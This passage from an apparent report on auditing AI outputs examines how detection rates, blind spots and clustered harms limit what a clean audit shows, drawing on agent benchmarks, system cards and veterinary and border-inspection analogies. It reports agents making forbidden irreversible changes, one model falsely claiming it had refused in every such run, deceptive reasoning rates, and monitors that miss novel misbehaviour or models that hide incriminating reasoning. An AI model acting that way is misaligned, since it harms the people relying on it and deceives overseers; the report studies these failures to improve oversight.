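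Both studies still need a floor for p. Allowing an estimate of 0.8 to be wrong by 37.5% amounts to assuming that p is at least 0.5, so the experts who supply the estimate and the permitted error in effect supply the floor too.

### When a worse detection rate calls for a smaller sample

A lower detection rate always requires a larger sample when the target rate and confidence are fixed, but it can reduce the best sample size when the aim is to minimise expected loss. In the herd example, with r at 0.001479, the best sample falls from 10 animals to 4 when the detection rate p drops from 0.9999 to 0.2. Under the fixed-confidence rule for a large population, the same drop would make the required sample five times as large (all figures calculated here).

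*Contending with uncertainty in conservation management decisions* (McCarthy 2014) illustrates the choice with a manager searching for an invasive plant. Before the search, there is a 10% chance that the plant is present. That chance falls the longer the manager searches without finding it. The manager wants to reduce both this chance and the search time, but lowering one raises the other. To find the best balance, the manager has to express the harm of missing the plant and the effort of searching in the same units. A fixed confidence level avoids that step, but ignores how much each extra hour of searching reduces the chance of missing the plant.

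For AI outputs, the constant cost of inspection makes the calculation simpler. Let k be the cost of inspecting one output and a the additional loss if the audit finds nothing and developers leave a harmful model unchanged. For small pr, the part of the expected loss that depends on the sample size is

km + a × exp(−prm)

The auditor should keep inspecting until the next output costs as much as it is expected to save. This gives a best sample of

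m = ln(apr/k) / (pr)

if apr is greater than k, and zero otherwise (derived here). A lower p has two opposite effects. It makes the audit need more outputs to have the same chance of finding harm, which increases the sample. It also makes each inspection less valuable, which reduces it.

The next table, calculated here, compares this sample with the one needed for 95% confidence. It uses the same values as the earlier AI example: a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, an inspection cost of 1 and an additional loss of 900,000.

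| Detection rate | Sample for 95% confidence | Sample with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3,700 | 8,200 |
| 0.01 | 299,600 | 219,700 |
| 0.003 | 998,600 | 331,100 |
| 0.0015 | 1,997,200 | 200,100 |
| 0.001 | 2,995,700 | 0 |

As the judge gets worse and its detection rate p falls, the sample size that minimises loss grows until p is about 0.003, where apr/k is about 2.7, and then shrinks to zero. An auditor who does not know p may therefore be unable to tell whether to enlarge or shrink the sample when the judge gets worse.

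The confidence level that minimises loss also depends on the detection rate. At the best sample size, the chance of missing the problem is k/(apr). With a detection rate of 0.8, this is about 1 in 700, so the auditor should aim for far more than 95% confidence. With a detection rate of 0.003, it is 37% (calculated here). If a regulator requires 95% confidence, the first auditor should inspect more outputs than the rule requires. The second would have to spend nearly a million on inspections, which is more than the loss they are meant to prevent, and would do better to spend the money on a better judge.

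### When the detection rate may be zero

If the auditor cannot rule out p = 0, the worst case is an audit that never recognises harm, so inspecting more outputs only adds to the cost. The minimax rule is unhelpful here because it selects the cheapest audit, which is to inspect nothing.

The herd model gives nearly the same result. With no false alarms, the minimax choice is to test one animal, because one test costs less than none under the cost formula of Troffaes and Gosling. With their specificity of 0.999, the minimax choice is to test two animals at an infection probability of 0.001479. Even a test that never detects the disease is then slightly useful, because its false alarms remove a few infected herds by chance (calculated here).

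An audit can still be the most robust choice in an info-gap analysis. In the AI example, doing nothing has an expected loss of 1 million. If the auditor can accept a loss of 500,000, the most robust choice is to inspect about 260,000 outputs, which keeps the loss within that limit as long as p is at least 0.0072. If the limit is 200,000, the most robust choice is to inspect about 79,000 outputs, and p must be at least 0.048 (calculated here).

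The two methods differ here because the theorem of Troffaes and Gosling no longer connects them. Once the range includes detection rates at which inspection is not worth its cost, the lowest achievable worst loss levels off at 1 million. Info-gap analysis gives a more useful recommendation, but only by planning for detection rates above a certain value and accepting failure below it.

Managers trying to eradicate an invasive species face a similar problem. In *Robust decisions for declaring eradication of invasive species*, Rout, Thompson and McCarthy (2009) asked how many consecutive surveys should find nothing before managers declare a species gone. Stopping too early risks letting the species spread again, and continuing costs money. The unknown in their analysis is the probability that the species is still present after a given number of clean surveys. They concluded that managers who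 want their decision to be robust to errors in this probability should carry out at least as many surveys as would minimise expected cost.

In the study's example, the estimated probability that the species remains after d clean surveys is 0.136^d. Suppose that each survey after the first costs 1, wrongly declaring eradication costs 1,000, and the managers want to keep the expected total within 10 (these costs are invented). Four surveys minimise the expected cost, at 3.3. If the managers measure errors as a proportion of the estimate, as the study does, the most robust choice is ten surveys. The expected total would then stay within 10 even if the true probability were as high as 1 in 1,000, although the estimate is about 2 in a billion (calculated here).

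In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), Sniedovich argues that the study's proof contains an error, and he gives a counterexample to its main conclusion under a second way of measuring errors, which appears in the study's appendix. He also objects that the analysis relies on estimates that the study itself describes as considerably uncertain. If the estimates are little better than rumours, he writes, it may be best to ignore them. The most robust choice is then to stop after a single survey, because this tolerates the highest probability that the species remains. With the invented costs, one survey keeps the expected total cost within 10 if this probability is at most 1%, compared with 0.1% for ten surveys (calculated here).

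His conclusion follows from ignoring the estimates, but ignoring them also removes the reason to survey. A clean survey is worth paying for because it should lower the probability that the species is present. If managers cannot assume even that, they cannot rule out a detection rate of zero, and it is sensible to spend as little as possible on surveys. Most managers know that their surveys sometimes find the species. Rout and colleagues accept that the uncertainty must be small enough for someone to choose a reasonable estimate. Similarly, before deciding how many outputs to inspect, an AI auditor needs some evidence that the judge can recognise the harm.

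### Harm rates and detection rates that move together

The calculations so far treat r and p as separate unknowns, but they could be related, as they may be for new diseases. A new version of a model might fail in unfamiliar ways, which would make harmful outputs both more common and harder to recognise.

In an invented example, an auditor starts out considering harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 equally likely, and detection rates of 0.9 and 0.1 equally likely. The audit inspects 3,000 outputs and finds no harm. The table gives the chance, calculated for this report, that the harm rate is 1 in 1,000.

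| Relationship between the unknowns | Before the audit | After a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Higher harm rate goes with the higher detection rate | 50% | 6% |
| No relationship | 50% | 32% |
| Higher harm rate goes with the lower detection rate | 50% | 49% |

In the last row, the auditor learns almost nothing from the clean audit, because a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 with a detection rate of 0.1 gives nearly the same product as a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 with a detection rate of 0.9. The auditor's separate beliefs about r and p are the same in every row, so getting them right is not enough to work out what a clean audit shows.

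Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, studied this kind of problem using the herd model itself. The method is for analysts who know a quantity's range, and perhaps its mean or median, but not its full probability distribution. It represents the quantity with a probability box, a pair of curves that enclose every distribution consistent with what the analyst knows.

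Iskandar keeps the sample at ten animals and uses probability boxes for the infection probability, which lies between 0.0002 and 0.0032 with a median of 0.0016, and the outbreak cost, which lies between 5 and 20 million with a mean of 10 million. The detection rate and specificity have ordinary distributions with averages of 0.85 and 0.90, which are more realistic than the original paper's 0.9999 and 0.999.

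The calculation divides each of the four quantities into 20 slices, giving 160,000 combinations, and finds the lowest and highest expected loss for each combination. If the quantities are independent, the probability of each combination is known. If their relationship is unknown, a computer searches for the combination probabilities that make a large loss most or least likely, while keeping the information about each quantity unchanged.

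When all the inputs are independent, the probability that the expected loss exceeds 3 million lies between 0 and 0.477. If the only change is to assume that tests with a higher detection rate tend to have a lower specificity, the upper end is 0.475. It rises to 0.525 when Iskandar keeps that assumption and also leaves open how the infection probability and outbreak cost are related to the detection rate and specificity. The unknown relationship therefore accounts for the whole increase of five percentage points.

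This change is small compared with the width of the original interval, which comes mainly from not knowing the distributions of infection probability and outbreak cost. Iskandar's result supports his general advice that independence needs justification. But the herd example is a poor guide to how much an unknown detection rate matters, because officials test so few animals. Specificity also has a much larger effect than detection. At a specificity of 0.90, officials running ten tests per herd would condemn 65% of healthy herds because of false alarms (calculated here).

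Comparing the extremes of the detection rate confirms this. With an infection probability of 0.0016, an outbreak cost of 10 million and a specificity of 0.90, the expected loss is 1.24 million if the test never misses and 1.30 million if it misses every infected animal (calculated here). For an AI auditor who inspects thousands of outputs and confirms each flag, the same change could reduce the chance of finding a harm from almost certain to almost zero.

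## How much AI audits miss, and misses that share a cause

Few people have measured how much audits of AI systems miss. Existing studies cover narrow settings and report detection rates from zero to nearly 100%.

### An ordering agent and its automatic gate

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. A program generated test conversations, each with five to nine messages from the customer. A model judge marked each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could note suspected bugs. A separate automatic gate gave the overall verdict.

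To find what the gate missed, people read the full conversations and the agent's commands to the ordering system. In one batch they found nine recurring problems, two of which the gate had caught. In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, none of which the gate had caught.

These numbers are small, so two out of nine is compatible with a true rate from 6% to 55%, and none out of 23 with a rate of up to 14%. The larger batch also seems to include the smaller one, so it is hard to see how the gate caught two problems in the smaller batch without failing any conversation in the larger one. The two-out-of-nine figure counts kinds of problem, not faulty conversations, so an auditor can't use it as p in the formula for a clean audit.

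The misses came mostly from how the parts were connected. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule, and it did not use the judge's scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate passed all 220. Of these notes, 114 described problems with order confirmation or cart contents. The judge had no category for such problems and filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice.

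In one test scenario, a customer with an order in the cart mentions a newly discovered dairy allergy and asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent has to compare the allergy with the items already in the cart. The judge classified this scenario under brand voice too. This is an extreme case of APHIS's point about laboratories, that what matters is the detection rate of the whole process.

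Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detects the defects but the rest of the system discards the observation. That is probably true of some notes, but it is unclear how many notes were correct. The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations, whereas two people who each read a sample of 80 without seeing the judge's output flagged only 15 and 9. If many of the notes were false alarms, letting unconfirmed notes trigger the gate would have stopped many faultless conversations.

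The two readers also missed defects. Both flagged the same eight conversations, and another eight were flagged by only one reader. Seven of that second group contained a real defect. The reader who flagged fewer conversations therefore caught at most 9 of 15 real defects, or 60% (calculated here).

The gate might do better with real customers, because the program generated an unusually large share of problems that appear only when someone compares several messages, and the judge handled those worst. The judge was better at errors visible in a single message, such as a made-up statistic or a reply in the wrong language.

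### Damage that a transcript can hide

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured harm without relying on transcripts. In its benchmark, AgentRelBench, AI agents carry out 20 customer-service and IT tasks in a simulated company. After each run, a program compares the company's database with its starting state. The run counts as damaging if the agent made an irreversible change outside the scope of its task. Khurdi collected 2,128 runs from nine models.

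No model caused damage on every run of any task. In the development set, 13 combinations of model and task caused damage at least once, and on average 80% of their runs were clean. For five more combinations, from models Khurdi had kept back for a final test, the average was 57.5%. Khurdi had decided beforehand that fewer than eight combinations would be too few to confirm the result.

The database comparison should detect any forbidden change, so a run that looked clean was clean. The 80% therefore does not mean that the detection rate was 20%. An audit of one run misses the problem when the agent happens to behave well that time, just as a border official can test a healthy animal from an infected herd, and auditing more runs solves this.

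For example, Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on one task in 5 of 32 runs, or 16%. The number of runs k needed for a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once is

k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 5/32) = 17.6

so an auditor needs 18 runs. Since 32 runs give only a rough estimate, the true damage rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 33%, and the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 8 to 56 (calculated here). If the auditor used a grader that recognised only half of the damage, 18 runs would become 37 (calculated here).

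More runs do not help if the grader never recognises the damage. In the task where database damage was most widespread, the agent was supposed to stop before changing a computer system because a board had not yet approved the change. Llama 3.3 70B made the change in 12 of 16 runs, and in all 12 it reported that it had refused. A grader who relied on the model's own account would have passed those runs, but might have noticed the change by also reading the agent's commands.

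Khurdi had expected other models to do the same, and had written down in advance what would count against this expectation, but they mostly did not. gpt-oss-120b caused damage in 12 runs and claimed to have refused in none of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 caused damage in four runs and claimed to have refused in one.

The simulated company came with its own automatic checker, from an earlier benchmark called EnterpriseOps-Gym. Khurdi's published results include 58 damaging runs on the approval task. The checker failed all 37 runs in which the agent had altered the status of the change request, but passed the other 21, in which the agent had altered something else, such as the description or the implementation plan, because it did not check those fields.

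The checker therefore detected 64% of the damage on average (calculated here), but it always caught one kind of damage and never caught the other. The three models in the final test mostly caused the kind it missed, and it caught only 2 of their 20 damaging runs. An auditor who had measured the 64% on a different mix of models and applied it to these three would have greatly overestimated the checker's detection rate.

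Khurdi designed the tasks so that agents would sometimes but not always cause damage, which means the 80% is not an estimate for ordinary office work. Stronger models also caused damage on fewer tasks. The smallest did so on 7 of the 20 and the strongest on one.

### Harm rates that AI companies have published

AI companies have begun to publish how often certain problems appear in their users' conversations. The table lists several of these rates, along with any detection rates stated with them. Two of the rates come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models. The figures for the older GPT-5 come from an account of its system card by AEI, an American think tank.

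| Source | What the rate counts | Rate | Stated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Weekly ChatGPT users with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | None |
| Sharma and colleagues, January 2026 | Claude conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | Almost 90% for the initial screen |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 replies that may break the harassment policy | 0.056% | None |
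| OpenAI, April 2026 | Severe misbehaviour by GPT-5.5 as a coding agent inside OpenAI | 0.01% | 97.6% for clear cases, 69% for borderline ones |
| AEI, on GPT-5 | GPT-5-thinking responses with deceptive reasoning | 2.1% | 84% |

OpenAI produced both GPT-5.5 figures by taking real conversations or coding sessions with earlier versions and having the new model redo the last step, so these figures are not direct counts from logs.

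OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning, which again measures users' distress, shows how much an unknown detection rate can matter. Sharma and colleagues cite an estimate of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, and OpenAI's figure of 0.15% would mean 1.2 million of them. If the detection system missed half of the cases and raised no false alarms, the real number would be 2.4 million (calculated here). OpenAI does not say what share of cases it detects, and warns that small differences in measurement can change such low rates considerably.

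An unknown detection rate cancels out of a comparison between two models only if it is the same for both, and a new model's failures may be harder to recognise. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of undesirable responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If the detection rate had fallen from 80% to 40% with the update, a measured fall of 65% would correspond to a real fall of only 30% (calculated here).

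An unknown detection rate also makes small rises hard to interpret, even when estimates are given to four decimal places. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs from the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 0.047% that would not. The 0.056% for GPT-5.5 is a fifth higher. A change in the mix of conversations could explain the rise, and so could a judge whose detection rate had risen from 70% to 84% while the real harm rate stayed the same (calculated here).

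Sharma and colleagues also found signs that users had actually come to believe something false or acted on it in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%). The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the initial screen discarded 10% of these cases, as it did for moderate and severe problems in general, the rate would be 0.053% (calculated here), which is above the interval. The researchers regard their estimate as a probable lower bound, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never come back to mention it.

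For GPT-5, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of cases. If both figures held for the same traffic, there would be nearly as many false alarms as misses, so the number of flags would be close to the actual number of cases.

OpenAI tested its monitor for coding agents on 21 real transcripts that people had labelled severe, running it ten times on each. The monitor rated them severe 97.6% of the time. On another 63 transcripts that people considered borderline, it did so 69% of the time. If the borderline transcripts counted as severe, the overall detection rate would be about 76% (calculated here), so the rate depends heavily on which transcripts people count as severe.

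The sample is still only 21 cases, even though the monitor ran ten times on each transcript. If it had caught all 21 every time, that would show with 95% confidence only that its detection rate is at least about 87%, assuming that the transcripts were a random selection of severe cases (calculated here). The selection cannot have been entirely random, because it could include only transcripts that someone had found. A measured rate can also go out of date as models change. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, this model is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in the written reasoning that monitors read.

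### Why an average detection rate can mislead

Suppose that a sample contains five harmful outputs and that the audit recognises 80% of harmful outputs on average. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of missing all five is

0.2^5 ≈ 0.0003

Now suppose there are five equally likely kinds of harm, and the audit always recognises four of them but never the fifth. A faulty model produces only one of the five kinds. The average detection rate is still 80%, but if the model has the fifth kind of fault, the audit misses every harmful output in the sample, however many there are. The chance of missing all five harmful outputs is therefore 0.2, more than 600 times as high as when misses are independent.

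The next table compares these two cases with one in between, where 10% of faults are invisible to the audit and it detects 89% of the outputs from the other faults. The average detection rate is 80% in every column (all calculated here).

| Harmful outputs in the sample | Chance of missing all: independent misses | 10% of faults invisible | 20% of faults invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
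| 2 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 20 | Practically 0 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

The first row is the same in all three columns, so an auditor who tests the audit on single examples and reports only the average cannot tell the three cases apart. But they lead to very different conclusions about a large sample.

Let b be the probability that a model's fault lies in a blind spot, and v the detection rate for faults that do not. If the fault makes a share r of outputs harmful, the chance of a clean audit is (derived here)

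Pr(clean audit) = b + (1 − b)(1 − vr)^m

As the sample size m grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first term, b, does not change. If b is 0.2, no sample can give more than an 80% chance of finding the fault. An auditor who wants 95% confidence needs b to be below 0.05.

Because of the same limit, an auditor who initially gives the model a 50% chance of being faulty can lower that to about 17% at best after a clean audit (calculated here).

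Troffaes and Gosling's herd model has no such limit because it assumes that misses are independent. Iskandar's analysis of dependence covered links between the model's inputs rather than links between misses.

Most AI systems probably have several kinds of fault. If an audit can't detect a fifth of the harmful outputs but detects all the rest, a sample containing five harmful outputs will almost always reveal at least one. If developers then remove every kind of harm the audit can detect, a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 falls to 1 in 5,000, and every later audit will find nothing. The audit would still recognise 80% of the old examples, but its detection rate for the remaining harm would be zero.

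A second judge helps only if it misses different outputs from the first. If two judges each recognise 80% of harmful outputs and their misses are independent, at least one of them recognises 96%. If they have the same blind spot, perhaps because both run on the same underlying model, the figure stays at 80%. If a flag counts only when both judges agree, independent misses reduce the combined rate to 64%, while identical misses leave it at 80% (calculated here). An auditor who multiplies the rates of successive stages, as in the earlier example of a classifier, a judge and a human reader, may therefore underestimate the audit's overall detection rate.

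#### Measured blind spots

OpenAI tried to measure how well its monitor for coding agents would detect a kind of misbehaviour that its instructions did not describe. Researchers removed one category of misbehaviour at a time from the instructions, or cut nearly all the detail about it, and ran the monitor on transcripts from that category. The monitor rates severity from 0 to 4. Of the transcripts that belonged at level 3, the monitor still placed 95% at level 2 or higher, but fewer than half at level 3.

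OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read transcripts at levels 3 and 4, so they might see fewer than half of the severe cases of a new kind of misbehaviour, compared with nearly all severe cases of familiar kinds. The monitor still gives most of the new cases a raised score, which makes the problem easier to fix than if it missed them entirely. OpenAI is developing further stages to pass unusual cases from the lower levels to people.

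Human readers can all miss the same errors too. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the small language model that Apple offers app developers. They took 3,019 short answers that the model had given with high confidence, of which 2,161 were wrong. They then trained a classifier to separate right from wrong using 15 features that a user could see, such as length, hedging and stated confidence. The classifier scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

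A reader who knows the subject or looks up the answer can do better than this classifier. But reviewers who judge an answer by how it sounds would have very little evidence, and ten of them would have no more than one. Pandey and colleagues reduced confident made-up answers from 75% to 3% by asking the model the same question several times and discarding answers that disagreed, although the model then left more questions unanswered.

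User feedback is a poor guide to harms that users enjoy. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A company that searched for harm mainly in complaints and thumbs-down ratings would tend to miss these conversations, even if it read every complaint carefully.

### Harms that cluster

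Harmful outputs can also share a cause, such as a user who keeps asking for the same thing, a task that an agent handles badly, or a sensitive topic. In the Claude conversations, the rate of moderate or severe problems was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health and wellness, and below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations.

How much clustering affects an audit depends mainly on how the audit draws its sample. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful and each user has 30 conversations. Reviewers pick 100 users at random and read all 3,000 of their conversations. If the harmful conversations are spread at random, the chance of finding none is 5%. If they all come from 1 user in 1,000, whose every conversation is harmful, the chance is 90% (calculated here). If the reviewers instead drew 3,000 conversations individually from the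 entire log, the chance would be about 5% in both cases.

Little is known about how strongly AI harms cluster in practice, but Khurdi gives an estimate for agents. Across 100 combinations of model and task, the occurrence of damage had a correlation of 0.212 between runs of the same combination. In the development set, the correlation was 0.124. Both are well above the range of 0 to 0.05 that Stevenson gives for non-communicable animal diseases.

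With groups of 30, a correlation of 0.212 gives a design effect of about 7.1. An audit of 3,000 outputs in such groups would give about as much information as 420 independent outputs. If it found no harms, the upper bound on the harm rate would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 140 (calculated here). Khurdi's tasks were meant to provoke damage, and the groups were tasks rather than users, so the correlation in a chatbot's log could be different. Still, the low correlations from veterinary work do not look like a safe default.

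#### A bias in border records

Clustering can also distort harm rates that people calculate from incomplete records. Border agencies often note only whether a consignment passed or failed, without the number of infested units. If inspectors check n units per consignment and a share S of consignments fail, an analyst can try to recover the infestation rate:

infestation rate = 1 − (1 − S)^(1/n)

This works if every consignment has the same infestation rate. Suppose half the consignments are clean and half are 1% infested, and inspectors check 600 units in each. Nearly all the infested consignments fail, so S is about 50% and the formula gives an infestation rate of 0.12%, but the true average is 0.5% (calculated here). A failed consignment counts once in the record whether inspectors found one infested unit or twenty, so the most heavily infested consignments add far too little to the estimate.

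Trouvé and Robinson, in *Estimating Consignment-Level Infestation Rates*, checked how much this matters using 9,364 consignments of live plant material that arrived in Australia, for which inspectors had, unusually, recorded full counts. Infestation varied between consignments in 38 of the 40 groups of plants. On average, the estimates from pass-or-fail records were about 0.3 times the estimates from the counts. Accounting for the country, the companies involved and the date reduced the variation by only 14% on average.

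An analyst who has only the pass-or-fail records cannot correct the bias, or even tell whether there is one. Trouvé and Robinson show that the bias can reverse priorities. If one group of plants has a true rate of 1% that appears to be 0.1%, and another has a true rate of 0.3% that is measured correctly, an agency will send its inspectors to the second group even though the first has the higher true rate.

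An AI auditor could make the same mistake by recording only whether a user, a day's log or an agent's run contained any harm. As a remedy, Trouvé and Robinson recommend recording how many units the inspectors checked and how many were infested, which takes little effort. If an AI auditor also recorded which user, task and model version each output came from, they could see how strongly the harms cluster.

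### Reviewers who rarely see a harmful output

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening. In AI audits, it would mean that the detection rate p depends on the harm rate r, and that human reviewers detect harms least reliably when harms are rare, as they usually are.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) starts with data from an earlier laboratory study. After some practice, university students had sorted images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous, knowing in advance what share would be cancerous. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. When cancerous cells were more common, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

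Companies that pay people to label data often ask several people about each item and take the majority answer. Epping and colleagues simulated this with groups of seven, and in most conditions it reduced errors. At a share of 10%, it increased the misses. If three readers each recognise a cancerous cell with probability p, independently of one another, the majority recognises it with probability

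p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than p whenever p is below 0.5. With p at 0.489, as in the laboratory data, a majority of three would recognise 48.4% of cancerous cells and a majority of seven 47.6% (calculated here). The loss is small, but an auditor would be paying seven people to do slightly worse than one. Counting an output as flagged when any reader flags it avoids this problem, at the price of more false flags to check.

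The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. In every group, 20% of the images that needed a label showed cancerous cells. Users also saw images with known answers mixed in, and the app told them whether they had labelled these correctly. Cancerous cells made up 20% of these feedback images for some groups and 50% for others.

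When cancerous cells made up 20% of the feedback, individual users missed around 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells in the other images. When the share was 50%, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The images to be labelled were equally hard in both cases, so the difference came from what users had got used to seeing. The experiment did not vary how rare cancerous cells actually were. The evidence for the effect of rarity comes from laboratory studies.

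How the app asked the question also mattered. When nine users gave yes-or-no answers and the feedback contained 20% cancerous cells, the majority missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Other users estimated how likely each cell was to be cancerous. The researchers adjusted each person's estimates, averaged those of nine people, and then adjusted the average, using images with known answers for both adjustments. This reduced the misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Without the final adjustment, the averages systematically understated the chance of cancer and missed more than half of the cancerous cells.

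These results come from one image task done by students and app users. Epping and colleagues say the effect may differ in content moderation. The lowest prevalence they studied was 10%, and harmful AI outputs are often a hundred or a thousand times rarer. The 51.1% suggests that careful readers of chatbot logs could miss a large share of harms, but it isn't an estimate of the share they would miss.

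The people who confirm flags may face similar conditions. In the earlier example, about ten of every eleven flags were wrong, so only about 9% of the flags they checked would show real harm. That is close to the share at which the students missed half. Reviewers may get used to dismissing flags and dismiss some that are right.

An auditor who measures reviewers on a test set that is half harmful will therefore probably get too high a detection rate. If reviewers recognise 80% of the harms in such a test but only 49% when harm is rare, the bound from 3,000 clean outputs would be about 1 in 490 instead of 1 in 800 (calculated here). The auditor needs the detection rate for when harm occurs at the target rate, which is the harm rate the audit has to be able to notice.

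The prevalence effect is less of a concern when harm rates are well above the target, because reviewers who often see harmful outputs get better at spotting them. This is the favourable case in the earlier example of linked unknowns. But unfamiliar faults in a new model make harmful outputs harder to spot, and an auditor cannot know which effect is stronger without measurements.

A model judge that reads each output separately is not influenced by the harmless ones it has already read, so the rarity of harms should not directly make it miss more of them. But training on human labels can still pass on people's tendency to miss rare cases. Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on the labels from their experiment. When the majority's yes-or-no labels had missed 28% of the cancerous cells, the classifiers trained on them missed 24% in new images.

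## Ways to learn the detection rate

According to *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), finding out how often a judge errs, and in which direction, takes trusted labels or tests with varied phrasings. Consistent verdicts don't reveal a judge's detection rate, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. Auditors can get trusted labels by paying experts to read outputs or by planting outputs they already know to be harmful. They can also estimate the detection rate by comparing several audits of the same outputs, but this requires assumptions about how the audits' errors are related.

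### Expert review of random outputs

Experts read a random sample of outputs and identify the harmful ones, without knowing which outputs the audit flagged. The share of those harmful outputs that the audit had flagged is the estimated detection rate. If the experts find 100 and the audit had flagged 80 of them, the estimate is 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.71 to 0.87 (calculated here).

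At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, finding 100 harmful outputs takes about a million reviews. At two minutes per review, one person would need more than 18 years of full-time work (calculated here).

A cheaper method is to have a model judge read the million outputs, have people confirm its flags, and ask experts to read only a sample of the outputs that passed. Suppose people confirm 80 harmful outputs, and experts then read 10,000 passed outputs and find no harmful ones. By the rule of three, the passed outputs could still contain about 300 harmful ones, so the detection rate could be as low as 80/380, or 21%. If the experts instead read 100,000 and found two harmful ones, the lower bound would be about 56% (calculated here).

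These figures depend on the experts being right, and an output that confuses a judge may confuse an expert too. If the judge catches 80 of 100 harmful outputs and the experts recognise only 10 of the 20 it missed, they will report a detection rate of 89% (80 of 90, calculated here) instead of 80%.

### Planted harmful outputs

Auditors can also mix known harmful outputs into the ones awaiting inspection and count how many the audit catches, as Norway's laboratory does with tapeworm eggs. A planted output should go through the entire process, including the step that confirms flags, because the audit can miss a harm at any stage.

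If the audit catches all k planted outputs, the 95% floor on p is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

p^k = 0.05

If an audit catches all 30 planted outputs, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its detection rate is 0.905. If it catches 28 of the 30, the bound drops to 0.80. A bound of 0.99 would take 299 planted outputs with no misses (calculated here).

The floor applies to the mix of harms that the auditor planted. If the 30 outputs were six examples each of five kinds of harm, catching all six of one kind would show only that the detection rate for that kind is above 0.61 (calculated here). Six examples are still enough to reveal a kind of harm that the audit never detects, because it would miss all six.

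Planted outputs cannot reveal a blind spot for a kind of harm that nobody planted. The automatic checker in Khurdi's approval task would have caught all 30 planted status changes, but it missed every damaging run that changed only other fields. Planted outputs may also be too easy to catch, because auditors choose cases they are sure about. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents did much better on clear cases than on borderline ones.

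Planting too many harmful outputs can also make the measured detection rate too high, because people miss fewer harms when they see them more often. If 30 are planted among 3,000 real outputs, about 1% of what reviewers read is harmful. To keep the planted share at 1 in 10,000 with the same 30, reviewers would have to read 300,000 outputs.

A model judge that reads each output separately does not have this problem, but it may do worse when one text contains several harms. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on code with known security flaws. In C files, Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the flaws when each file had one, but 46% when each had nine. Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues call this pattern "count bias" in *MultiVulnBench*. It matters less if a single flag is enough to send the whole file to a person. But an auditor who plants nine harms in one transcript and counts them individually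 will probably underestimate how well the judge detects a harm that appears alone.

### Comparing two audits

Biologists estimate how many frogs live in a pond by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many frogs in a second catch are marked. Geer (2015) recommended this method, called capture-recapture, to computer-security specialists. Auditors can use it when two audits have inspected the same outputs, treating the harmful outputs the first audit found as the marked frogs.

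Suppose audit A leads to 40 confirmed harmful outputs and audit B to 30, with 12 on both lists. Audit A found 12 of B's 30, so its detection rate is probably about 40%. If its 40 finds are 40% of the total, the log contains

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

harmful outputs. The two audits found 58 different ones, which leaves 42 unseen. An approximate 95% interval for the total runs from 65 to 129, so the number unseen could be anywhere from 7 to 71 (calculated here).

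Epidemiologists use the method to estimate how many cases a register has missed, and *Sensitivity of an international notification system for wildlife diseases* applies it to reports of animal disease. Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022) tested it on deaths from work accidents in Norway in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the mortality register 141, with 98 in both, which gives an estimate of 246 deaths in total. After the researchers added two compensation registers, the four registers together also contained 246 deaths.

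Gjertsen and colleagues concluded that the method was highly valid, but the agreement is weaker evidence of that than it seems. Another pair of registers gave an estimate of 265. Also, 58 of the 246 deaths appeared in only one register, so others may have been missing from all four.

#### Misses that the audits share

The calculation assumes that audit A is no more likely to find a harm that B found than one that B missed. This assumption fails if both audits miss the same kinds of harm. Suppose the log held another 100 harmful outputs that neither audit could detect. The lists would still have 40 and 30 entries with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be 100, although the true total would be 200.

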